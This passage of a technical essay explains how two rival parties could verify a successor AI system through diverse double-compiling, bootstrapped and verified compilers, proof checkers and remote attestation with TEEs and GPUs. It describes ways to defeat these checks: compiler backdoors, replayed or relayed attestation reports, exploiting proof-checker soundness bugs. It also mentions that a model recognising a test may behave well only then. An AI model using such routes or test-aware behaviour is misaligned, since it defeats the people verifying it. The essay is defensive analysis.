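The remedy is to use a second compiler from elsewhere. Henry Spencer suggested this in a short 1998 posting. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out the method's assumptions, proved that it works when they hold, and tried it on real compilers.

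Suppose A and B want to test a compiler K, and they have its source code, s_K. An earlier compiler P, the "parent", is supposed to have produced K, and they have P's source code too, s_P. They also have an independent compiler T. Write c(s, X) for the executable that compiler X makes from source s. The test has three steps:

1. Compile the parent's source with the independent compiler: X₁ = c(s_P, T).
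2. Use the result to compile the source of the compiler they are testing: X₂ = c(s_K, X₁).
3. Compare X₂ with K, bit for bit.

We should expect a match even though different compilers produce different machine code. X₁ will look nothing like P, but both come from the same source, so they should behave the same way. Wheeler gives the example of a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers that haven't been tampered with will turn it into different executables, but both executables will print 4. X₁ and P are themselves compilers, so their output is another executable. Given s_K, P produced K, so X₁ should produce K too.

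If K contains a backdoor that is not in its source, X₂ won't contain it unless T put it there. In the common case where K is its own parent, so that s_P = s_K, the results look like this:

| Compiler under test | Independent compiler | K rebuilds itself | Double-compiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Match | Match |
| Backdoored | Clean | Match | Mismatch |
| Clean | Backdoor that affects this source | Match | Mismatch |
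| Backdoored | A different backdoor | Match | Mismatch |
| Backdoored | The same backdoor | Match | Match |

Only the case in the last row fools the parties. T can even be malicious, as long as it contains nothing that would affect this test in the same way as K's backdoor. It can also be slow, produce slow code, or generate code for a different kind of processor. Cox points out that the parties don't need to know which compiler is suspect, because a match clears both unless they share a backdoor.

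The test has other requirements. T must be able to compile P's source code and must interpret it as P's authors intended. The programs that run the compilers, copy the files and compare the results must not interfere with the test, and an attacker may target them, as Thompson's doctored disassembler shows. The compiler that s_P describes must also be deterministic. Wheeler had trouble with this in tcc, a small C compiler, which stores certain 10-byte numbers in 12-byte slots and never sets the two spare bytes. The contents of those bytes varied with the environment, which made the comparison unreliable until he changed the line of source responsible.

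A match means that K does what its source code specifies, which makes the source worth reading, but K may still be unsafe. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* mentions a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that in 2016 was quietly adding telemetry calls to the programs it compiled. Double-compiling would not typically detect such behavior, so the parties would have to find it in the source.

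### The experiments with Lisp and GCC

Wheeler tested the method on an actual attack. Wolfgang Goerigk had written two small compilers for a dialect of Lisp, one correct and one with a trusting-trust backdoor. Both compiled a factorial program correctly and could regenerate themselves from the correct source. They differed only when they compiled a particular login program. Wheeler used an ordinary Lisp system as the independent compiler, and the result matched the correct compiler but not the corrupted one. The differences between the result and the corrupted compiler included code that checked for the login program, which a correct compiler would not need.

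He then applied the method to GCC, the free compiler that most Linux distributions ship, to show that it works on a large industrial program. He used Intel's icc as the independent compiler. He argued that the two were unlikely to share a backdoor because different organisations make them and Intel could not legally have copied much of GCC's code into icc.

Getting a match took a long time. icc could not compile the versions of GCC he first wanted without errors, so he settled on the older 3.0.4. GCC wrote the name of its working directory into the executable, so he had to use the same directory throughout. The results still differed, and after a laborious search he found that GCC's build procedure, contrary to its documentation, did not fully rebuild GCC. It copied one library from the previous stage instead of recompiling it, so the finished compiler contained code generated by two different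 compilers. After he corrected the procedure, the results matched bit for bit.

This is good evidence that the method scales, but weaker evidence about the GCC that people were using. Wheeler had to build his own copy to test because Fedora, the Linux distribution he started from, had not recorded enough information to reproduce its copy. He tested only the C compiler, not the assembler, linker, standard C library or operating system. He says including them would only take more effort, which is probably right, but A and B would have to make that effort.

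### Why this suits rivals

Unlike most security procedures, double-compiling doesn't require everyone to trust the same thing, because A and B can each use a different independent compiler.

They first agree on the source code s_P and s_K and fix its hashes. A then picks an independent compiler T_A, and B picks T_B. Each carries out the two compilations on its own hardware, and they compare

c(s_K, c(s_P, T_A)) and c(s_K, c(s_P, T_B)).

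If the results match, A knows that its own compiler led to this executable, whatever T_B was. B can reason the same way about T_A. B gains nothing by copying A's answer, since A relies only on its own build. The parties don't need an existing copy of K. They can each use the matching executable to compile the successor's software separately, then add the hash of the finished program to the tree.

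To defeat this, B would have to get its backdoor into T_A as well. Wheeler observes that the defender can choose the independent compiler after the attack. A should therefore wait until the hashes are fixed, and then choose T_A without telling B. A could also write T_A itself, since it would only need to compile s_P once, even if that took a week.

A mismatch is harder to deal with because it shows that one of the assumptions has failed but not which one. As the GCC experiment illustrates, the cause may not be malicious and may take great effort to find. B could also create mismatches on purpose to stall, but this would only delay A, which would still have its resources.

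### Growing a compiler from 357 bytes

A party that distrusts every existing compiler can build its own by **bootstrapping**. It starts with a program small enough for a person to check by hand, uses that program to build a slightly more capable one, and repeats the process until it has a modern compiler.

GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, has done this for ordinary PC processors. Its packages used to depend on a "seed" of about 250 megabytes of ready-made executables, which the project's *Guix Reduces Bootstrap Seed by 50%* describes as practically impossible to audit. The seed that now starts the chain is a 357-byte program called hex0-seed, according to the project's *The Full-Source Bootstrap*.

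The hex0 program reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes out the corresponding bytes. Its own source code is a list of such pairs with comments beside them. The pair 58, for instance, is an instruction to fetch a number from the processor's stack. A reader can compare the 357 bytes with the 714 digits one at a time, so GNU Guix counts the seed as source code. The chain goes from hex0 through a series of slightly more capable tools to M2-Planet, a simple compiler, and then to Mes, which includes a C compiler written in Scheme. The remaining steps, which are more conventional, build the GNU system from C.

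Besides the 357 bytes, Guix depends on a running operating-system kernel, a processor that works correctly, and a ready-made copy of Guile, a Scheme interpreter that directs the builds. A backdoor in the kernel or in Guile could in principle recognise a later stage and alter it. Someone also still has to read the large amount of source code that the chain uses in place of an enormous, unreadable executable.

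A and B could reduce these risks by each running the whole chain on a different kernel and make of processor, then comparing the resulting compilers. This applies the idea of double-compiling to the layers beneath the compiler. Go, the Google programming language that Cox works on, has a compiler whose ancestry is simpler to trace. Each version is built from an earlier release, going back to Go 1.4, which is written in C, so the compiler never has to compile itself. That leaves the C compiler at the bottom of the chain, which A and B can check by double-compiling.

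### Compilers with proofs

Both methods show that a compiler matches its source, but not that it translates correctly, because the source may contain mistakes or a well-hidden trap. A **verified compiler** comes with a mathematical proof that its output does what the input specifies.

The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and his collaborators developed and verified with Rocq, a program for writing and checking proofs that until recently had the name Coq. Its main theorem concerns source programs that avoid undefined behaviour, meaning operations to which the C language assigns no meaning. For any such program s, with C(s) as its compiled form,

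behaviours of C(s) ⊆ behaviours of s.

The compiled program can do only what the source allowed. With this theorem, A has to check that the proof is valid and read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. That is much less reading than the compiler's source, which A no longer has to search for tricks.

However, the theorem covers only the translation from C to assembly language, and an ordinary assembler and linker then produce the machine code. The theorem also applies only to the compiler's description in Rocq. To run the compiler, its developers convert that description into an OCaml program and compile it with the normal OCaml compiler, which could contain a trusting-trust attack.

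CakeML, a verified compiler for a language in the same family as OCaml, deals with that problem. Its developers ran the compiler on its own source inside a proof assistant, HOL4. This produced machine code and a proof that the code implements the compiler, so they didn't need an unverified compiler to create the executable. The proof still assumes that the chip matches a mathematical model of the processor and that the operating system loads the program correctly. Neither CompCert nor CakeML produces code for GPUs, where a successor like A and B's would do nearly all its computation.

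All these theorems are also only as reliable as the program that checks the proofs, which is another executable. In *The new Reflections on Trusting Trust*, ezyang (2011) noticed that Thompson's circular problem recurs when people use a proof checker to verify itself, since a corrupted checker would approve itself.

### Bugs in the proof checkers

Proof checkers like Rocq and Lean have a core, the **kernel**, that checks every step of a proof. The rest of the system can contain errors, as long as the kernel rejects bad proofs. A **soundness bug** is a flaw that lets someone prove a false statement. A single one is enough to prove any statement, including that a particular compiler is correct, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. The programs in the first section that cooperate only after finding a proof would be just as vulnerable, since the argument that nobody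 can exploit them assumes the proof system is sound.

In the summer of 2026, people found a series of these bugs. *CVE-2026-72703*, published by OffSeq, describes a flaw in how Rocq checks that recursive definitions end. Since version 8.20, Rocq had accepted certain definitions that never end, and a user could turn one into a proof of a contradiction. Version 9.2.0 fixed it. The flaw in OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* is worse for anyone auditing a proof, because Rocq's command for listing the unproved assumptions behind a theorem reports none for the false proof it allows. In August, OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, recorded that no fix was available.

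These discoveries give little reason to doubt CompCert's theorem, because an honest author is unlikely to exploit such a flaw by accident. They give more reason to doubt a proof that B supplies, because B might exploit one deliberately.

Lean's troubles are more instructive because its users had prepared for them. Several people have written separate checkers that examine Lean proofs independently of the official kernel. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a proof, produced with the help of AI, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Nobody has settled it. The official kernel accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, an outside checker that Chris Bailey had written in a different programming language.

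A post by skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, reproduces much of the Lean developers' explanation. The official kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda checked that part, but it had an unrelated bug, which its users had reported and fixed a week earlier. The proof passed a week-old copy of nanoda because that copy wrongly accepted the part the kernel had skipped. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report.

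Another outside checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel. *Lean4Lean* (2024), the paper that introduced it, presented it as a way to restore independent checking but conceded that there were reasons not to write a truly independent checker in Lean itself. The bug came from the official code, not from the use of Lean. The part of lean4lean that handles these definitions was a port of that code and lacked the same check.

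The developers had a fix within an hour of receiving a short version of the false proof. According to the notes to version 4.32.2 of Lean (2026), the bug worked even against comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest. Patrick Hulin had found an earlier, less serious bug with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, where such a program could already do plenty of damage, according to the notes for Lean 4.32.1. The developers found more bugs when they reviewed the kernel again for version 4.33.0, and Lean lists one further soundness bug that could get past comparator.

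Faults outside the kernel can also make a false proof appear checked. In September, the security firm Trail of Bits produced a very short bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean displayed as checked (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The fault was in a function outside the kernel that cuts pieces out of strings of text. Anthropic describes how its model Claude, working largely on its own, produced an apparently genuine Lean proof of the same theorem by way of 29,511 smaller theorems. Hardly anybody will read a proof of that size, so confidence in it depends almost entirely on the checker.

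One response is to keep kernels small. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* criticises Lean for putting too much into its kernel. It also admits that many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs, and that another bug could appear tomorrow.

For A and B, the order of events matters at least as much as the size of the kernel. In double-compiling, A can choose its compiler after B has committed itself. With proofs, B usually moves last, because the checkers are public. B can study all of them and then write a proof that exploits a different bug in each, as the Collatz proof did. A can reverse this order by making B commit to a hash of the proof first, then checking the proof with a program that A wrote itself and never showed to B. One person wrote the checker Nanoda, so an AI agent with a lot at stake could presumably write several.

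### When an AI writes the tools

The same agents could write their own independent compilers. A would then avoid one of the practical obstacles Wheeler faced, which was that only a limited number of compilers could handle GCC's source code.

These compilers may be less independent than they look, and two written by the same language model should probably count as one. Wheeler could point to two organisations with separate staff and a legal barrier between them. But if A and B, or their engineers, both asked the same model to write a compiler, the two compilers might contain the same mistakes. If somebody had tampered with that model, both compilers might contain the same backdoor, and the parties would be in the last row of the table without knowing it.

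In Thompson's attack, the compiler's source is clean, and the executable carries the backdoor from one version to the next. If an AI model writes each new version of the compiler, it could instead put a subtle weakness into the source every time. Double-compiling would not detect this, because the executable would match the source. The only defence is for each party to audit the source itself, and to be more suspicious of it than people normally are of code that compiles and passes its tests.

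### What nobody has tested in an AI system

Very little of the software that runs a large model has gone through anything like Wheeler's test. No one appears to have published a double-compiling test of a machine-learning compiler or a GPU toolchain.

| Part | Can both parties read the source? | Double-compiling test |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Yes | Wheeler matched GCC 3.0.4 |
| Assembler, linker, standard C library | Yes | Outside Wheeler's test |
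| Operating-system kernel | Yes, for Linux | Outside Wheeler's test |
| Python and machine-learning frameworks | Yes | None known |
| Machine-learning compilers, such as XLA and Triton | Yes | None known |
| Nvidia's GPU assembler and main arithmetic libraries | No | Outsiders can't do one |
| Firmware and microcode | Mostly no | Outsiders can't do one |

The open-source parts look manageable. XLA and Triton, which turn the description of a neural network into GPU routines, are largely C++ programs, so A and B could establish a C++ compiler by double-compiling and then use it to build everything above it. However, machine-learning compilers often time several versions of a routine and keep the fastest, so two untampered builds can produce different code unless the agreed design fixes the choice.

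Closed-source tools leave a gap in these checks. For Nvidia's chips, Nvidia's own software turns the output of these compilers into final machine instructions, and its driver sometimes does this only when the program starts, after A and B have compared hashes. They can avoid this late translation by producing the final instructions in advance and hashing those, but they would still rely on Nvidia's assembler, which they can't double-compile without its source. They could write their own assembler and arithmetic routines, but they would have to work out the chip's instruction format, which Nvidia doesn't fully document.

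If that is too much, A and B can at least obtain Nvidia's software separately, each through a channel the other doesn't control, and compare hashes. This would expose a copy that B had altered, but not a backdoor that Nvidia ships to everyone, so A would still have to judge whether B could have had a backdoor put there.

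## Getting a machine to prove what it has loaded

A and B now have a reference value for every file in the design, including the compiled programs. The machine that will receive their resources still has to show that it loaded those files. It does this by remote attestation, sending signed measurements of its software to whoever wants to check them.

### The roles

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, gave names to the roles involved. The Internet Engineering Task Force published the document for information, so it isn't formally an internet standard, but it gives engineers a common vocabulary:

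- The **attester** is the machine that produces evidence about itself.
- The **verifier** judges that evidence.
- The **relying party** uses the verdict to decide what to do, for example whether to hand over its money.
- The **endorser**, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the machine can measure and sign reliably.

Someone also has to provide the reference values. Manufacturers usually do this for their own products, but A and B have computed the successor's values themselves.

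One organisation can fill several roles. Intel, for instance, makes processors and runs a cloud service that acts as verifier. Birkholz and colleagues allow one party to be both verifier and relying party, and A would do better to take both roles and check the evidence on its own computer. If A relied on someone else's verdict, B could deceive A by corrupting that verifier, without tampering with the machine's evidence.

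### Recording what loads

When the machine powers on, each component hashes the next before starting it, beginning with code that the processor's maker fixed in read-only memory. Each hash must be recorded before the hashed component runs, and that component must not be able to change it. Otherwise, a modified loader could replace its own hash with the genuine loader's hash.

The machine therefore keeps the hashes in a register that software can't write to directly. On many PCs, this register is in a **trusted platform module** (TPM), a small security chip. As Osborn and Challener (2013) explain, software can only ask the TPM to extend the register with a new measurement. The TPM then computes

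new value = H( old value ‖ measurement ).

The three-digit toy hash from the Merkle root example shows how this works. It adds 7 times the left number to 3 times the right number and keeps the last three digits. Suppose the register starts at 000. The loader's measurement is 214, the operating system's is 583, and the successor's is 826, which is the root of the agreed design.

| What the machine loads, in order | Register after one | After two | After three |
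|---|---|---|---|
| Loader (214), operating system (583), successor (826) | 642 | 243 | **179** |
| Loader (214), operating system (583), altered successor (465) | 642 | 243 | **096** |
| Loader (214), successor (826), operating system (583) | 642 | 972 | **553** |

A and B can calculate beforehand that the register should end at 179. Altering the successor or loading the same three components in a different order gives a different value. The order matters because a program that runs early can interfere with everything that loads after it.

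After loading the altered successor, B might try to repair the register. This is easy with the toy hash, because B can extend 096 with an invented measurement of 169 and get the right value, 179. With SHA-256, finding such a measurement is infeasible. Osborn and Challener describe the older TPM 1.2, whose registers use the vulnerable SHA-1, so A and B should choose a chip that supports SHA-256.

If the register ends at the wrong value, A can't tell from that value which component differed. PCs that follow the Trusted Computing Group's *PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) therefore also keep a log of what they measure. A can repeat the calculation from the log and compare the result with the register. If they match, the log is accurate, and A can look for the entry that doesn't belong. The log needs no special protection because a false entry would make the result differ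 from the register.

The machine can still start the wrong program, but the register will then hold the wrong value, so A can refuse to go ahead. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, a TPM doesn't measure anything itself. Another component has to supply the hashes. If the code in read-only memory supplied a false hash for the loader, the TPM would record it like any other. A therefore has to trust both that code and the TPM.

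### The challenge and the verdict

Suppose the machine starts the agreed successor on Monday, and B saves the signed report. On Tuesday, B restarts the machine with a program of its own and sends A Monday's report. The signature is valid and the register value is 179, so A would be fooled.

To prevent this, A first sends the machine a **nonce**, a long random number that it has never used before. The machine's hardware then signs a report

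σ = Signₖ( R ‖ n ‖ d ),

where k is a private key that never leaves the hardware, R is the contents of the registers, n is the nonce, and d is any extra data that the running program wants to include. The report from Monday contains a different nonce, so A rejects it. B should send a nonce of its own, since it has the same reason to worry about old reports.

A must also check that k belongs to a genuine chip and not to a program B wrote to imitate one. The manufacturer gives each chip its own key and issues a **certificate**, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. In practice, the manufacturer's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs the chip's key. A gets the root key in advance and follows the chain of certificates from there to the key that signed the report.

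A then has five checks to make:

| What A checks | What B could do if A skipped the check |
|---|---|
| The certificates lead from the manufacturer's root key to the chip's key | Sign a false report with a key that B generated |
| The signature matches the report | Change the report on its way to A |
| The nonce is the one A just sent | Send an old report |
| The registers match the reference values | Run a different program and report it truthfully |
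| Debugging is off and the firmware has no known holes | Change the successor's memory after it starts |

Birkholz and colleagues also describe a narrower arrangement, in which the verifier stores one machine's key instead of the manufacturer's. A would then accept reports only from that machine, not from every chip the manufacturer has certified. This suits joint construction because A and B can record the public key while they assemble the machine.

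### Tying the transfer to the verdict

Once A is satisfied, it has to send its passwords and keys to the program it has just checked, in a form that nothing else can read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) contains a design that would do this. Pattern Labs is an AI security company, and the design is for a model owner who wants to run a model in a cloud company's data centre without letting the company see the weights. The owner stores the weights there in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key on a separate key server. The key reaches the program as follows:

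1. The program, running in a TEE, generates a new pair of keys and includes the public one in its attestation report, as the extra data d.
2. The key server checks the report.
3. If the report passes, the server encrypts the decryption key with the program's public key and sends it.

Only the attested program has the private key, so only it can read the reply. A could send its own passwords in the same way.

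Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key server. The cloud company's key service is the most convenient, but anyone who takes over the owner's account can edit the rules and release the key to themselves. A server on the owner's premises avoids this, but the owner then has to write code that checks attestation reports correctly, which is hard. The server could also run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. A should keep the server on its own premises, because it needs to be able to refuse until the last moment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key server offline except when someone needs it, and A needs it only once.

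### Isolating the successor after it starts

A correct register value doesn't help A much if B can then change the successor's memory. TEEs are designed to prevent this. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect an entire **virtual machine**, a simulated computer that runs as a guest on a physical one. The processor encrypts the guest's memory and stops the host's software from reading or altering it, though whoever runs the host can still switch the guest off.

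In TDX, a protected piece of Intel software hashes the guest's initial contents and provides four registers that the guest can extend, by the rule above, as it loads more software. In SEV-SNP, a small security processor on the AMD chip hashes the initial contents, but the guest has to arrange its own record of anything it loads later. Both systems' reports have room for 64 bytes of extra data, enough for a nonce and a hash.

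Older TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single program and had too little memory for large models. Protecting a whole virtual machine removes that limit but adds its operating system to the trusted computing base. A and B should strip that operating system down to what the successor needs.

The initial measurement usually doesn't cover the weights, because they come from a disk after the guest has started. The successor's loading program therefore has to hash them and add the result to a register or to the report. It has to hash the copy already in protected memory, because if it hashed the files on the disk and then read them again to load them, B could swap them in between. Duddu and He's system avoids this gap by hashing the copy of each input inside the TEE.

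### Adding the GPUs

The successor's model would run on GPUs, which are separate chips that the processor's protection does not cover. NVIDIA has therefore built TEE features into its data-centre GPUs, starting with the H100. The GPU and the guest exchange keys to set up an encrypted channel, and the GPU produces its own signed report.

A needs reports from both the GPU and the processor. In June 2026, Intel (2026) published a sample result for two of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. It lists the versions of the driver and the start-up firmware, and shows that they match NVIDIA's reference values, that debugging is off and that the nonce is correct. It doesn't cover the model, so B could load any weights onto a genuine GPU and get the same result. The processor's report covers the program and the weights but not the GPU, where doctored firmware could change the answers.

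Two valid reports could also come from two different machines. The successor's program should therefore itself check the GPU's report before it opens the encrypted channel and sends any weights. Since the processor's report covers that program, A can read the agreed source code and see that the program makes this check.

In Intel's combined service, software on the machine collects the processor's and GPU's reports and sends them to Intel, which checks the processor's report and forwards the GPU's to NVIDIA. NVIDIA compares the GPU's report with its own reference values, and Intel returns a single signed result. Intel can also check the GPU's report with its own verifier, but that verifier still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. A would also need to get these from NVIDIA if it did all the checking itself. NVIDIA doesn't publish all of the GPU firmware's source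 code, so a match shows only that the GPU is running firmware NVIDIA released.

A model that needs several GPUs requires a report from each. One request to Intel's service can cover up to eight GPUs and returns a result for each, along with a single overall pass or fail. The overall result covers only the GPUs in the request, so if B left out a tampered eighth GPU, the other seven would still pass. A shouldn't rely on the overall result alone and has to compare the list of GPUs with the agreed design.

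Eight GPUs is also a practical limit. Eight B200s, with about 180 gigabytes of memory each, can hold a trillion weights at one byte per weight but not at two. A larger successor would run on several servers, each with its own processor and GPU reports. Birkholz and colleagues call this a composite device. One part gathers the evidence from the others and adds a description of how they fit together, and the verifier has to evaluate every part.

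The connections between GPUs are harder to check than the GPUs themselves. The model's intermediate results travel over them, so someone who could alter that traffic could change the successor's decisions without touching any measured file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't cover these connections and treat the accelerator as a single device. NVIDIA advertises encrypted links between its Blackwell GPUs, which would make Blackwell a better choice than Hopper, the H100's generation. For accelerators with no TEE features, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attaching the chip to the processor's TEE, but warn that this isn't fully secure because the data travels to the chip unencrypted.

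### What it costs

On recent hardware the protection adds fairly little running time. Duddu and He cite earlier benchmarks in which running inside a TEE caused a slowdown of less than 7 per cent. Their own system, the Trusted Model Environment, used a TDX guest with one H100 and models of 7 to 9 billion weights. It took 58 to 65 seconds to hash a model, but had to do so only once, at the start. At that rate a terabyte of weights would take about an hour, although several processor cores could hash it in parallel.

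Measuring and signing during use added between 0.02 and 0.18 per cent to the running time. Duddu and He reduced this overhead by generating a signing key inside the TEE, having the hardware attest that key once, and using it to sign everything afterwards. In one application this cut the overhead by a factor of about 24. However, each later signature shows only that the program still holds the key, because the hardware does not read the registers again.

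Running a model without a GPU is far more expensive. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3.1-8B on a CPU inside Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE. The enclave generated 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while an ordinary GPU generated 202 tokens a second at $0.12, so the enclave cost about 48 times as much. Their headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with a CPU without an enclave. They guessed that using GPUs with TEE features could reduce the overhead to about 5 times, and newer benchmarks suggest it could be lower still.

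Agents that mostly call outside services have different overheads. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) also used Nitro Enclaves, for an agent that sent all its model calls elsewhere. Responses and safety checks took 25 to 38 per cent longer because everything had to pass through encryption and network relays. Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic one, mainly because the enclave has to keep its whole software system in memory.

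Cost would become an obstacle for A and B only if they distrusted GPUs so much that they ran the successor on processors alone.

### Showing that a computation ran

The attestation described so far shows that the machine loaded certain code. People also use "attestation" for evidence that a particular computation ran to completion, or that an agent has some property, such as honesty. These are separate claims, and A can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

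Code that loaded correctly may later stop running as written. Suppose the successor's program has a bug that lets a specially written message take control of it, and B sends that message an hour after the machine starts. The register will still contain 179, because it records measurements made during loading, and B has no reason to make the hijacked program add anything.

Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, draw the same distinction. Ordinary attestation certifies what software is on a device, but guarantees nothing about what the device then computes. A **proof of execution** adds this:

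1. The verifier sends a nonce and specifies a function, with an input if needed.
2. The device runs the function. The root of trust monitors it and aborts the run if anything interferes.
3. If the function finishes, the root of trust signs a statement covering the nonce, the function's code and starting point, the input and the output.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares each item with what it expected.

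Kiri and colleagues built this for a microcontroller that runs small neural networks, for example to classify images from a camera. It added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07 per cent, to each run. They also kept the neural-network code out of the most privileged part of the chip, which reduced the trusted code there by about 96 per cent compared with earlier designs. A bug in the neural-network code can still spoil its own results, but it can't take over the part that signs the proofs. The successor's machine should have the same separation. Monitoring is much harder there, because the microcontroller has a single core and the successor would run on many processor cores and several GPUs at once.

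The Trusted Model Environment produces something similar for language models. Duddu and He first have the TEE sign a hash of the weights, giving σ_M, and a hash of the private input, giving σ_in. After the model has answered, the TEE signs

σ_inf = Sign( H( system prompt, σ_in, σ_M, output ), n ).

A party that checks σ_inf learns that this model, with this prompt and this input, produced this output. It doesn't need to see the other parties' inputs, because the statement contains only hashes of them. When several parties share a run, one hardware signature on a Merkle root covers them all.

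This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the program inside the TEE computes the hashes and pairs the output with the model. An attacker who took over that program with a crafted input could pair any output with any model and get a valid signature. A therefore has to rely on the source code having no bugs that allow such a takeover, whereas in a full proof of execution the root of trust monitors the run from outside the program.

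Jin and colleagues' system, Proof-of-Guardrail, covers even less of the agent. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs and outputs and blocks those that break its rules. A developer runs a public guardrail inside the enclave and then loads a private agent into it. For each answer, the enclave signs the guardrail's measurement together with a hash of the question and the answer. To simulate cheating, Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the report 100 times and the answer 100 times. Verification caught every case.

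The enclave never measures the agent, however, and the agent may escape the guardrail if it can run commands inside the enclave. In the experiments, the agent used GPT-5.1, which OpenAI runs on its own servers, and one of the guardrails was mainly a call to a model hosted elsewhere. This setup is reasonable for a chatbot whose developer wants to keep its design private, but it would be useless for A and B because the evidence would not cover the part they care about most.

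Proof of execution also assumes a computation that ends, whereas A and B want the successor to keep running. They could have it prove each decision, but most of those proofs would arrive after the handover, when A can no longer act on them. Proof of execution still seems worthwhile before the handover, when A can send the successor an unpredictable question, receive the answer with a proof, and run the same question on its own copy of the design. If A and B have made the successor deterministic, the two answers should match bit for bit.

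### Public logs

Apple uses attestation on a large scale in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's users can't agree on reference values in advance, as A and B can, so Apple publishes the measurements of its server software in a **transparency log**. A user's device sends a request only to a server whose attested measurements appear in the log, and researchers can inspect the published software.

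A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to but can't secretly change. The operator signs a Merkle root that covers every entry so far. Anyone who has kept an earlier root can ask for a short proof that the current log still contains everything the earlier one did. The operator could still show one log to one reader and a different log to everyone else, so readers have to compare the roots they receive.

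The log makes it hard for Apple to run special software for a single victim, because the altered version would need a public entry that anyone might notice. It gives much less protection against tampered hardware. Apple designs the chips, supplies the reference values and operates the servers, so it is the endorser and also controls the attester. Users who trust Apple not to put a backdoor in its chips may find that acceptable, but A could accept it only if it were sure that B had no influence over Apple.

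A and B also have less to gain from a log. They have already fixed the value they expect, and A will compare it with the machine's report directly. A log mainly deters cheating by making it discoverable later, and B will have nothing to fear from discovery once it controls A's resources.

### Attesting a property

RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* defines attestation as technical assurances about relevant properties of a system, such as an AI model's performance, fairness or robustness. The same page also discusses a signed hash of the software on a machine under the same heading, but this is very different. The successor's register could hold the right value even if the successor were unfair, fragile or hostile to A.

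*Attestable Audits* connects the two meanings. An auditor with secret test questions and a developer with a secret model each load their encrypted files into a TEE, which runs the test without revealing either side's files to the other. The TEE then signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score, and publishes it in a transparency log. When a member of the public later uses the model, another TEE confirms that the model's hash matches the one in the log. It signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the score.

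Schnabl and colleagues tried this on three tests of 500 prompts each. In the enclave, the model scored 51.4 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and gave toxic answers to 2.4 per cent of the prompts in a test of harmful conversations. The signed statements are good evidence that those runs gave those scores. But they are only as informative about the model's character as the tests are, and a model that recognises a test can behave well only while it is being tested. Jin and colleagues similarly say that nobody should advertise Proof-of-Guardrail as proof of safety. The content filter they used caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe messages, and a dishonest developer can study a public filter to find a way past it.

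A and B need an attested audit less than a regulator does, because each has the complete design. Each can test the successor on its own computers, with questions the other never sees, and trust the results. Both can then use the hash in the attestation report to check that the machine has loaded the design they tested.

They should also be careful with an optional step in *Attestable Audits*. A TEE can compress a model by rounding its weights and sign a statement that the small version came from the large one. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the developer could then audit the small version and deploy the large one, treating the audit as a valid approximation of an audit of the large version. Between rivals this would be a mistake, because the developer could prepare weights that behave differently once rounded. A therefore has to audit the version that will run.

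Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several manufacturers and letting each party choose later which report to believe, which suits rivals much better. A and B could extend this to the successor by running one copy on an Intel machine and another on an AMD machine, and letting it act only when both copies give the same output. If B had compromised one of the processors, the copies would disagree and the successor would stop. With the same model of GPU in both machines, the deterministic methods described earlier could make honest outputs match exactly, but both copies would then depend on NVIDIA. Using different GPUs would remove that dependence but make the arithmetic much slower. Either way, secrets would be less safe, since B would need to break into only one of the two machines to read the passwords A had sent.

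## How a genuine attestation can describe the wrong agent

Suppose the machine's report passes all five of A's checks, with the register at the agreed value of 179. A now knows that somebody with a certified key vouched for the agreed files after A sent the nonce. But the key may belong to a chip in a different machine from the one that will receive A's resources. B may have extracted the key from its chip, or somebody at the manufacturer may have signed the report without using a chip. The program could also change a minute after the report is signed.

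### A true report from another machine

Suppose the machine in front of A runs B's own program, while a second machine, hidden elsewhere, runs the agreed successor. When A sends a nonce, the first machine forwards it to the second and passes the second machine's true report back to A. This is a **relay attack**. The security researcher Bryan Parno named it the cuckoo attack in 2008, after the bird that leaves its eggs in other birds' nests. A can't detect it by reading the report, because everything in the report is true of the hidden machine.

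A has some protection if it encrypts its passwords with the public key in the report, because B's program then can't read them, though the hidden successor can. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that using only a nonce to link the report to the connection is weak, because an attacker in the middle can reuse the report for its own connection and read what both sides send. If the report covers the connection's certificate, the attacker also needs the matching private key.

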